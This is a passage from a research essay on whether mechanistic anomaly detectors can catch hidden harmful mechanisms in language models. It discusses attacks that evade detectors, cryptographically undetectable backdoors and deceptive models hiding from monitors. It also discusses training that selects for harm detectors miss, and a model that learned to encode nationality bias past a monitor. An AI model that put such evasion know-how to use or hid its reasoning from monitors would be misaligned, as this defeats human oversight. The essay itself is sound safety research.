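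## What changes if something is working against the detector?

The usual image benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a detector works against an opponent, because nobody chose the unfamiliar images to evade it. Research on adversarial images is a closer precedent. An attacker alters these images, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Several detectors of such images did well in their developers' tests, but many then failed against attackers who took the detector into account. Whether a MAD detector would also fail depends on what opposes it and what that opponent can observe and change.

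### Five situations a detector may face

| Situation | What the opponent can observe | What the opponent can optimise | Does the image OOD record cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | There is no opponent | Nothing | Yes |
| An outsider chooses the inputs | The model's outputs, and perhaps its weights and the detector | The input | Barely, but research on adversarial images does |
| An outsider shapes the weights | The training data or the weights, and perhaps the detector | The weights, and later the input that contains the trigger | No, but research on backdoors does |
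| A model wants to avoid notice but cannot see the detector | Its inputs, and whatever it has learned about how developers monitor models | Its outputs, and its own computation only indirectly | No |
| Training rewards whatever the detector misses | The detector's verdicts, if developers let them influence training | Every weight | No |

Almost all of the image OOD record concerns natural shift. The pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k had fooled human labellers, but only by accident. The tests on language models go a little further by including deliberate attacks. MOOD's jailbreaks were designed to get past an assistant's safety training, but not past a monitor. In the backdoor tests of functional attribution, an outsider had shaped the weights, but without trying to evade that method.

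A deceptive model would have a motive to hide from the detector, but it might be unable to inspect the detector or adjust its own weights. Training adjusts every weight, and it can adapt the model to the detector whenever developers act on the detector's output, even without any motive to hide.

### What happened to detectors of adversarial images

Early results were encouraging. The best of the three detectors in Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) relied on the finding that adversarial images place abnormal emphasis on the lower-ranked principal components, the directions in which ordinary images vary least. Hendrycks and Gimpel expected that attackers trying to bypass the detectors would have to make their images less abnormal or fail.

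Grosse and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial images come from a different distribution than ordinary ones, so statistical tests can catch them. Their test confidently flagged sets of 10 to 100 images. They also gave a classifier an extra output for adversarial images. This classifier either recognised them with over 80% accuracy or forced the attacker to make alterations more than 150% larger.

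Carlini and Wagner then examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial images were not. An attacker who knows which property a detector measures can look for an adversarial image that lacks it. Many of the detectors also missed images from attackers who did not know which defence was in use, so keeping a detector secret is not always enough.

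EleutherAI tested its detectors on adversarial images in an exploratory experiment. The Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an AUROC of about 0.8 for a standard image classifier, depending on the layer. For a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and a detector based on attribution patching did only slightly better than chance at most layers. One possible explanation is that an attack on a resistant classifier has to make the image more like a real example of another category, which would also make its activations more normal.

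EleutherAI concluded that adversarial images are relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques, but noted that it had not tested whether the detectors themselves could withstand attack. Its result therefore applies to an attacker who targets only the classifier. Earlier detectors had also passed their developers' tests before Carlini and Wagner showed that they could be evaded.

### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

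Detecting an adversarial image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. Call a detector robust at distance ε for a given picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either rejects it or labels it correctly. A robust classifier has to give the correct label every time, with no option to reject. Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

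1. Give the altered picture to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8, and an attacker has moved a picture of a cat by a distance of 4. If the detector accepts the altered picture, its label must be "cat", because 4 is within the detector's range. If the detector rejects it, the search must find an accepted picture, because the original is 4 away and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture first, but that picture is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector must label it "cat" too.

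The same principle applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

Nobody could run the search in practice. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each can move by up to four steps in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷² pictures to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. If he is right, a claim to detect attacks at distance 8 should be about as surprising as a claim to classify them correctly at distance 4.

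Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One of the 12 was the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, designed to detect both out-of-distribution images and attacks. Its claimed results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 81% accuracy under attack, when the best existing one reached 59%. The results for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detectors implied 76% on ImageNet, where the best existing classifier reached 30%.

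The main reason was that most developers had tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, which an attacker designs with the detector in mind. Even an adaptive test can be too weak. One detector from 2021 missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on at most 20% of normal pictures and an ordinary error rate of 5%. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector handles at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of pictures correctly under attack. The best classifier at half the distance handled 10% correctly. Tramèr concluded that stronger attacks could probably break the detector.

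The results fit the theorem closely where developers can prove how robust their systems are. On CIFAR-10, one detector had a proven accuracy of 37%, and the best classifier at half the distance had 39%.

The theorem applies only to an outsider who makes small changes to an input. It also requires a distance measure under which two steps of 4 never end more than 8 from the starting point. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which alter one region of a picture, does not meet this condition. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two prompts, and the theorem doesn't cover changes to a model's weights.

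A similar check is still useful for language models. Suppose somebody claims that a MAD detector flags every jailbreak, whatever the attacker tries, and rarely flags anything else. A chatbot that refused every flagged prompt would then be immune to jailbreaks and still useful. Anyone who would doubt that such a chatbot exists should doubt the claim about the detector equally.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

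In 2022 ARC proposed testing MAD against an adaptive attack, with the defender committing to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to plant a backdoor. If the defender reliably won, this would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms within a model.

The defender in this test gets to see the suspicious input. Without such an input, searching a model for a backdoor can be hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses a digital signature scheme to construct backdoored models that no feasible computation can distinguish from models without a backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter any input to change the model's output. But the paper also describes a defence that works while the model is running, by averaging its outputs over random changes to the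 input, assuming that the model's output varies smoothly.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned ARC's test into a mathematical game. A model here is a function that answers yes or no, and it belongs to a known class of functions. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses a source of inputs and an original function f.
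2. A random draw from the source determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function it is given and can run it on other inputs, but never sees the other function. Because the trigger is random, the attacker needs a method that works for almost any trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so the defender could only guess.

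### When the defender can win

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that answer yes above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but no such rule answers yes to 3 and no to 5. If d is the VC dimension, the best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

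max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by a factor that stays within fixed limits.

The attacker can win, for example, when the class contains every possible list of yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions, so that d = 1,000. If the attacker flips one answer, this changes a share ε = 0.001 of the list, so dε = 1. The altered list is as ordinary a member of the class as the original, so the defender can only guess whether a list has been altered.

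If the backdoor affects only one input in a million, a defender facing a class with d = 1,000 can usually win by retraining. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs, has a learning algorithm predict the answer to the suspicious input from the results, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's answer, the defender flags the input. On average, a sample contains only 0.2 inputs on which the original and backdoored functions disagree. Most samples therefore contain none, and the vote predicts what the original function would have answered. By the bound in the proof, this defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

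This looks promising for deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a well-behaved model, the backdoored function to a deceptive model, and the trigger to a situation in which the deceptive model defects. A neural network's VC dimension, d, is similar to its number of weights. If a deceptive model differed from a well-behaved one on much more than one input in d, ordinary training would probably expose the difference and remove it. The theorem favours the defender in the remaining cases.

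But ARC doubts that retraining would work on a deceptive model. The strategy relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning carefully. A new model trained in much the same way might become deceptive for the same reasons.

The paper's alternative to retraining is to draw a random function close to the suspicious one and check whether the two agree on the input. Functional attribution is somewhat similar, since it also compares a model with slightly altered versions of itself. ARC worries that such methods favour functions that are in some sense more natural, and that deceptive reasoning might count as natural if planning towards goals is a deep and general way to perform well.

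### Defending with limited computation

The retraining strategy in the proof takes exponential time, so it is useless for large models. A practical defence has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Here, "learn" means probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the algorithm must use random examples to find a function that very probably has a small error.

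Defence can also be easier than learning, for example with decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are made of random bits, the defender only needs to count the bits the tree checked and flag the input if the count is high.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender flags any input that takes 20 or more steps. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1/2²⁰, so at most about 0.1% of random inputs raise a false alarm. If the original and backdoored trees both took fewer than 20 steps on the trigger, they would read at most 38 bits between them. They would then disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least one in 2³⁸ (about 275 billion). So if the backdoor is rarer than that, at least one of the trees must take 20 or more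 steps on the trigger. Because the trigger is random, the original tree almost certainly takes fewer, so the backdoored tree takes 20 or more and the defender flags the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer, without running it on another input. It is the closest the theory comes to a working MAD detector. They think such defences may carry over to deceptive alignment better than retraining, since they could flag the mechanism a model uses to work out that it is no longer in training. But they have few examples of such defences.

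An obvious extension to other kinds of function fails. A formula built from logic gates can take 30 bits and answer yes when the last two are both 1. Thomas Read found a backdoored version that gives a different answer to only one of about a billion possible inputs, 29 ones followed by a zero. On random inputs, every gate in Read's formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that checked each gate for unusual signals would find none, even on the trigger.

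In a more direct version of the same formula, one part switches on for only two of the billion inputs, and the trigger is one of them. Rewriting the formula before checking it might therefore expose the backdoor. The example suggests that in a neural network, too, each component can look ordinary while the computation as a whole is extremely rare.

### When cryptography protects the backdoor

Some classes of function have no efficient defence if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means rewriting programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

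The theorem concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that are about as expressive as neural networks. The original function gives random-looking answers that depend on a secret key. The backdoored function uses a modified key that works for every input except the trigger, for which the function gives the opposite of the original answer. After obfuscation, a defender limited to polynomial time can do only negligibly better than chance at telling whether the circuit is backdoored, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

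This rules out a detector that works efficiently on every possible model, but not one that works on the models developers train. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such precise obfuscation, but considers a looser kind much more plausible, since researchers already struggle to understand most trained networks. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallower circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

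Developers also have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can record the whole training process, including the data. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the original key could easily spot the trigger. ARC hopes that training records could help in a similar way, and proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

### A model that cannot see the detector

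A deceptive model would probably have much less access to the detector than the attacker in this game has. It could learn about detectors in general from its training data, but it might never encounter the one its developers use or get any feedback from it. It would also have less direct control over its activations than over what it writes.

A theoretical result suggests that limiting attackers' access can help. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) proves a security guarantee for a classifier that may decline to answer, assuming that attackers have limited computing resources and can send queries but not see the classifier's intermediate values. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest otherwise, but their attackers could still search for inputs that fooled the classifier, which a deceptive model with only one chance to act cannot do.

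Hiding from the detector may also be inherently difficult. In an interview with Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu imagines a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no during training, so a detector should flag the first yes, before the model acts. The model cannot avoid this by choosing its words carefully, because it needs a yes to act.

The argument depends on a detector that can find the check, which nobody has yet built. Flagging every such new value would also raise false alarms. Xu estimates about one per million cases after a million clean examples, but only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A model trained before 2024 would set off the same alarm the first time its input gave the year as 2024.

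A model's access may also grow. Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* that developers already use models to write and select training data, and to train other models. A deceptive model in such a role could shape weights much as an outside attacker does. Carranza and colleagues therefore urge researchers who study adversarial attacks to treat models themselves as a new kind of adversary.

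### Selection without intent

Training can work against a detector even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by Johnston and colleagues, uses sycophancy to illustrate how this happens with human supervisors. People rate flattering answers more highly without realising it, so training on their ratings may make a model more flattering. Nobody intends this result, but training reinforces whatever the supervisors reward, including what they reward by mistake.

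When developers discard the models a detector flags, any harmful models left are ones it missed. Suppose they train 100 models, of which 10 contain a harmful hidden mechanism, and the detector catches 8 of the 10. If they discard those 8 and pick one of the remaining 92 at random, the chance of picking a harmful model falls from 10% to about 2%. Although the detector caught 80% of the harmful models in the first test, running it again on the chosen model adds no protection, because it has already missed both of the harmful models that remain.

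The pressure to evade the detector is much stronger if developers train a model directly to avoid being flagged. Each training step may then remove the harmful mechanism or just make it harder to detect, and either counts as success. Researchers have defeated activation-based detectors by training models against them. Functional attribution detected a backdoor in a model trained to make its activations look normal, but that training had not targeted functional attribution.

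Developers can't easily avoid this pressure completely, because they have to act on the cases a detector flags. Christiano and Xu both suggest taking the model offline and retraining it on those cases, which lets the detector's output influence the weights. Developers could keep a second detector out of training, but it would help only if it missed different cases from the first. On Llama, the sparse-autoencoder detector succeeded and failed in almost the same places as the Mahalanobis detector, so a model that evaded one would probably evade the other. An attribution-based detector would overlap less with the Mahalanobis detector, but such detectors were not reliable on their own.

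## Can a detector be built and checked without labelled anomalies?

Developers can build a novelty detector from normal examples alone. But without labelled anomalies they have to guess what it should measure, and they can't show that it would catch a failure nobody has foreseen. Labels would help with three jobs, and the table compares how people do each one without labels.

| Job | OOD detection on images | MAD on language models |
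|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Guess, because nobody knows which unfamiliar pictures will arrive | Guess, because nobody knows what the abnormal computation will look like |
| Setting the threshold | Accept a fixed share of normal pictures, usually 95% | Accept a fixed share of trusted cases, probably far more than 95% |
| Finding out whether the detector works | Test it on another dataset, such as handwritten digits | Test it on planted behaviours, because nobody has a stock of confirmed real cases |

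The largest difference is in the last row. A handwritten digit is clearly foreign to an animal classifier, but it is much harder to confirm that a language model acted for hidden reasons.

### The cost of not knowing where to look

Suppose a detector measures d independent activations, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and an anomaly shifts one of them by five standard deviations. As in the earlier example with 512 directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The anomaly adds 5² = 25 on average.

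With 10 activations, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the anomaly raises it by about 5.6 standard deviations. With 4,096 activations, the width of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is about 90.5, and the same anomaly raises the squared distance by only about 0.28 standard deviations. The AUROC falls from about 0.99 to about 0.58. Labelled anomalies could reveal which activation to watch, and a detector that measured only that one would have an AUROC above 0.999.

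A different score might do better without labels, but only if it happens to suit the anomaly. For example, a detector could use the largest deviation in any single activation. With 4,096 activations, a threshold of five standard deviations would flag only about 0.2% of normal cases and catch about half of the anomalies that shift one activation by that much. But if an anomaly of the same overall size shifted every activation by 5/√4,096, or about 0.08 standard deviations, the largest deviation would hardly change and the detector would be almost useless. Image detectors have the same problem, since Li and colleagues found that the best feature directions for one foreign dataset can be bad for another.

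Developers might hope to try many detectors and pick a good one automatically. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of doing this on 39 real datasets with known outliers, using 297 candidate detectors made from eight algorithms with various settings. Each selection strategy had to choose a candidate for each dataset without seeing the labels.

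The strategies that scored each candidate separately did no better than a random choice. Some of them rank a candidate highly if its scores fall into two well-separated groups, but a detector that gave each case a random score of 0 or 1 would also rank highly. Other strategies rank a candidate highly if it mostly agrees with the rest. These did better than a random choice, but no better than isolation forest, a standard detector, with randomly chosen settings. Isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best candidate on each dataset, so there were much better candidates that no strategy could reliably find.

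Ma and colleagues fitted the candidate detectors to data that contained the outliers, so a developer with a clean trusted set is somewhat better off. But the developer can use that set only to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, not to tell which of two detectors catches more anomalies.

### Tuning on known failures

Developers usually know about some failures and can use them to choose or train a detector, but this can make the detector worse at finding other failures. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that training on known anomalies that resembled normal data improved detection of similar anomalies but was likely to make detection of different ones much worse. Training on known anomalies was more useful when they looked unlike normal data. This is discouraging for MAD, because its main targets are failures that look normal.

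*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a case with coloured digits. All the anomalies in the classifier's training data were blue. It apparently learned that blue was abnormal and did not generalise to digits in other unfamiliar colours, such as a cyan five or a yellow eight. Outlier exposure has the same weakness when the training outliers are unlike the ones that come later.

A more cautious approach leaves the novelty score alone and adds a separate score for known failures. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender who has collected some anomalous cases could also penalise new cases whose losses move together with those of the collected cases. This should interfere less with detecting other failures, but it would still only improve detection of cases that share a mechanism with the known ones. Erik Jenner notes that developers might also have records of failed attempts to tamper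 with measurements, or could make fake anomalies. He would want to use such examples if they existed, and is unsure how useful general MAD research would be if specialised methods work better.

### The cost of rarity

A detector that measures the right thing still needs a threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable one exists. Suppose 10 of a model's million episodes, such as conversations or tasks, are anomalous, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.98, about what functional attribution scored on the contextual backdoor. If the scores of normal and anomalous episodes have Gaussian distributions with equal spread, their means are about 2.9 standard deviations apart.

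| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Anomalies caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 1 |

At the loosest of these thresholds, about one flag in 1,400 is a real anomaly. Checking all the flags at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. The detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99996 to catch nine of the ten anomalies with 10 false alarms.

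Real scores may not follow these bell curves, and AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the extremes, where the threshold has to be. A detector that gives most anomalies moderate scores and a few very high ones could catch more at the strictest threshold than a detector with a higher AUROC.

### How to set a threshold

Keenan and colleagues suggest two ways to set a threshold. A developer could choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and find the threshold that produces it on the trusted set. Or the developer could adjust the threshold continually, using the scores of recent cases.

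A fixed rate of 5% would flag 50,000 of the million episodes, so the developer would probably want a much lower one. But confirming a low rate takes a lot of normal data. The language-model tests of functional attribution used 313 trusted cases. If a developer tried a threshold on 313 fresh normal cases and got no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 normal cases without a false alarm. With fewer cases, the developer has to make an assumption about how the rarest scores are distributed.

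Feng and colleagues set their monitors to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so only about 22 conversations lay above the threshold. Even a well-measured false-alarm rate applies only to cases like the ones used to measure it. At the same threshold, the monitor with the Mahalanobis score flagged nearly all the safe conversations in Swahili.

A threshold that adapts to recent scores would work better after a harmless change like this, but it would also adapt to a harmful one. If 5% of episodes became anomalous, a detector that always flags the most anomalous 1% of recent episodes would still flag only 1%, and so would miss at least four-fifths of the anomalies.

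In their image tests, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best defence effectiveness rating, which they could find only because they had labels. They did the same for the rival methods that needed a threshold at run time, so those comparisons are fair. But a defender without labels would probably get a lower rating from the same detector.

### Why confirmed cases are missing

To test whether a detector catches hidden reasons, researchers need cases in which someone has confirmed that the reasons were there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack such cases for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To confirm that a false statement is strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

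Role-play makes it difficult to label a response as deceptive. In one test, a model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may therefore not have intended to mislead anyone.

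A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept to that identity and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answers were honest.

Some models write out their reasoning, and a written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence of deception. But if researchers took all their labels from written reasoning, they would label a deceptive answer honest whenever the model hadn't written down its plan. A detector that responded only to written mentions of deception could then score perfectly. This would be a particularly bad test for MAD, which is meant to catch reasons that don't appear in the text.

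Cases from ordinary use would be more natural, and an agent's actions may contradict its statements. Smith and colleagues expect these cases to be at least as hard to label, because the model's behaviour has more possible explanations. They also think it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings.

The labels needed for MAD are a little easier to obtain. A MAD detector only has to recognise that a computation differs from those behind the trusted cases, without determining what the model believes or intends. Researchers can plant such a computation and know exactly when it runs. It is less clear whether detectors that find planted anomalies would also find real ones.

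### Backdoors and quirky models as stand-ins

Smith and colleagues compare triggered behaviour to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators by reflex. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably following a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that such reflexes work much like strategic deception inside the model.

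This objection is most serious for a detector that learns from examples of deception. A MAD detector learns only from normal processing, so it could flag both a reflex and a strategy even if they don't resemble each other. But the stand-ins would still be misleading if planted mechanisms are unusually easy to distinguish from normal ones.

Jenner points out that training explicitly teaches a model to use its backdoor, whereas a scheming model would do something harmful for the first time after deployment. A backdoor may therefore have a mechanism of its own, reinforced by training, while a scheming model might use the same planning skills it uses for ordinary work. The difference also affects which defences make sense, because further training on trusted data can remove a backdoor, but for a scheming model that would just be more of the same kind of data it was trained on.

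Fine-tuning also leaves artificial traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations before and after training for a narrow purpose. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that these differences help auditors work out what the training was for. A MAD detector normally has no earlier version of the model to compare with, so it can't use the traces in the same way. But they suggest that a model with a planted behaviour may differ from a naturally trained one in ways that affect a test of the detector.

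*How to train your model organism* also cites a 2026 finding that interpretability results from models trained to misbehave depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking how natural such a model's activations are before relying on the model. Tests of MAD show some of this dependence. With the same simple backdoor in Gemma, the Mahalanobis detector did much better late in training than early.

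Researchers could try to give a model a hidden belief instead of a reflex. One way is to train it on many documents, written for the purpose, about a fictional world in which some claim is true. The model doesn't always adopt the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so the researchers still have to find out what it believes. If they also train it to conceal the belief, they can't rely on asking it. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect the model's behaviour in other ways. For example, a model that believes a user is a woman may answer that user differently even if it won't say what it believes.

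Jenner warns that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether one is. He suggests using many benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty. Some could use differences between mechanisms that ordinary models have already learned. Others could use adversarial examples, or patterns that hold in training but later fail.

A detector's failure on a stand-in anomaly is therefore more informative than its success. Every detector did poorly on the rule about city populations planted in Llama, which is good evidence that they would miss some real anomalies too. Functional attribution's near-perfect scores on backdoors show that it can find strongly trained mechanisms, but a model failure that develops without such training may be harder to find.

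### Holding out whole kinds of anomaly

A developer can simulate an unforeseen failure by keeping a known kind of failure out of the detector's training and tuning and using it only for testing. MOOD does this with seven kinds, so its results are better evidence about unfamiliar failures than a test on new examples of a familiar kind would be.

Some of the held-out kinds resemble each other, which makes it harder to tell why a monitor improves when its training data becomes more varied. Feng and colleagues noticed that guard models trained on one kind of deceptive tool use got better at catching the other kind. They therefore compared a single guard model trained on six kinds with six guard models trained on one kind each. Both setups benefit from similarities between the kinds, so the single model's advantage on secret tool use and scheming suggests that variety itself helped there.

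Seven kinds of failure are also too few to show that a monitor will usually catch a new kind. Even if the seven were a random sample of every kind that might occur, a monitor that did well on all of them could still fail on about a third of all kinds, at the 95% confidence level, since 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. But the sample isn't random, because researchers can hold out only the kinds they have already thought of.

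For MAD, a better version would hold out one of the model's reasons for an output while keeping the output the same. In research notes, awestover proposes using trusted examples in which a model sometimes does something, but always for one reason, and testing on examples in which it does the same thing for another reason. In an example taken from Paul Christiano, the model predicts in the trusted stories that a character will scream only when the character is frightened. In the test stories, it predicts a scream because the character is excited. A detector that distinguished the test stories from the trusted ones couldn't have relied on the output, and nobody would have had to plant the second reason. But it could still be responding to happier words in the test stories, and the researcher would have to assume that the model processes fear and excitement differently.

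### Reviewing what the detector flags

Once a detector is in use, people can review the cases it flags. If they judge those cases correctly, they learn how many are false alarms, but not how many anomalies the detector missed. In the example with a million episodes, the loosest threshold misses about three anomalies among 990,000 unflagged episodes. If reviewers also checked 10,000 of the unflagged episodes at random, they would have about a 3% chance of finding a missed anomaly.

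Judging a flagged case can be difficult too. A reviewer who sees a sensible answer may dismiss the flag as a false alarm, even if a hidden mechanism produced the answer. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the prompt to change what the model believes about its situation, then checking whether its behaviour changes. This could distinguish a strategy from a reflex, but it takes too much work to repeat for thousands of flags. Review is therefore most useful for finding new kinds of failure that people can recognise once they see them. If review confirmed a few cases, developers could use them as labelled examples.

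### What belongs in the trusted set?

The outputs in a trusted set must be normal, and the model must have produced them for normal reasons, but people can usually check only the outputs. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications so that a second copy of the model could decide on them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. If a developer put these summaries in a trusted set because the monitor had passed them, the detector would treat biased processing as normal.

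Keenan and colleagues tested how much contamination functional attribution could tolerate by contaminating its trusted set in several ways, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor. The table gives the AUROC for two versions of the method. One averages a new picture's correlations with all the trusted pictures. The other averages them within each category and uses the highest average.

| Trusted set | Average over all pictures | Highest category average |
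|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% contain the same trigger as the anomalies | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% contain the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% contain the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% contain a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| All pictures have strong random noise added | 0.985 | 0.717 |

Contaminating the trusted set with pictures that carry a different trigger makes almost no difference, because that trigger uses a different mechanism and the anomalies still don't resemble anything in the set. Contamination with the same trigger probably does more harm to the category version, because the backdoor makes the classifier put every triggered picture in the same category. If the trusted pictures are grouped by the classifier's answers, triggered pictures that are 5% of the whole set would be about a third of that category.

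These results are encouraging for a trusted set with a few bad cases, but they don't cover an abnormal reason that is present throughout the set. The loan summaries are one example. Another would be a deceptive model that cooperated in every trusted case because cooperation served its hidden goal. Choosing a method without labels is again hard, because the developer may not know which kind of set they have. The category version is better when the set is clean or only 1% of it contains the same trigger, but worse when that share reaches 2% or the pictures are very noisy.

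A developer could look for suspicious groups within the trusted set. When Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, the correlations between losses separated the backdoors from each other and from normal replies. A small separate group might therefore be a sign of contamination, but it could equally be a rare, harmless skill, and someone would have to decide which it was.

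The trusted set also has to be broad enough to cover the model's harmless behaviour. On the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the category version still had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted pictures, and using more than 250 improved it little. But that classifier has only ten categories. If a language model used some harmless skill in one episode out of 10,000, a random trusted set of 313 cases would have only about a 3% chance of including it. A detector that flagged every use of the skill would raise 100 false alarms in a million episodes, ten times the number of real anomalies in the earlier example.

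To have a 95% chance of including the skill, the trusted set would need about 30,000 cases, which makes it harder to keep clean. If one case in 10,000 also had a hidden bad reason, the set would contain three on average. Developers can instead start with a smaller set and add false alarms as they find them, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations. But if a reviewer mistakes a real anomaly for a false alarm and adds it to the trusted set, the detector becomes less likely to flag the same mechanism again.

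## Which forecasts can be drawn from the record, and how do they compare?

The image record supports four forecasts about MAD, which differ mainly in how they explain the failures of image detectors:

- The failures will repeat. MAD detectors will score well on easy benchmarks and poorly on subtle anomalies.
- Novelty scores will become a modest addition to trained monitors such as guard models.
- MAD will get better results than OOD detection, because looking at computation removes the main cause of past failures.
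- The image record is a weak precedent. The two tasks differ so much that results on one predict little about the other.

More than one of these forecasts can be right. A detector that misses most subtle anomalies could still be a useful addition to a guard model, and MAD could do well on backdoors but fail on deceptive models.

### The failures repeat

The argument that detection will fail again starts from the lack of labelled anomalies. Without them, a detector has to measure difference in general. A subtle anomaly changes little of what the detector measures, and harmless differences hide the change. Researchers also tend to start with easy anomalies, so early scores look better than later ones. This happened with images, and something similar happened in the first tests on language models. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes strong results on the original quirky models, but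 detectors did worse on later, harder versions of the test.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* contains much of the argument for this forecast but does not make the forecast. Li and colleagues say that detectors that rely on a classifier's features or confidence have no simple fix. Extending this to MAD is an inference from their findings. Johnston and colleagues come closer to stating the forecast. They expect real tasks to differ systematically from their quirky datasets, and warn that detectors may do no better than chance on real tasks. But they present this only as a possibility, based on their own mixed results rather than the image record.

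Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2016 softmax baseline, later assessed the field twice. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), he, Carlini and colleagues say the central challenge is to find representations that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. They cite as a symptom that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise.

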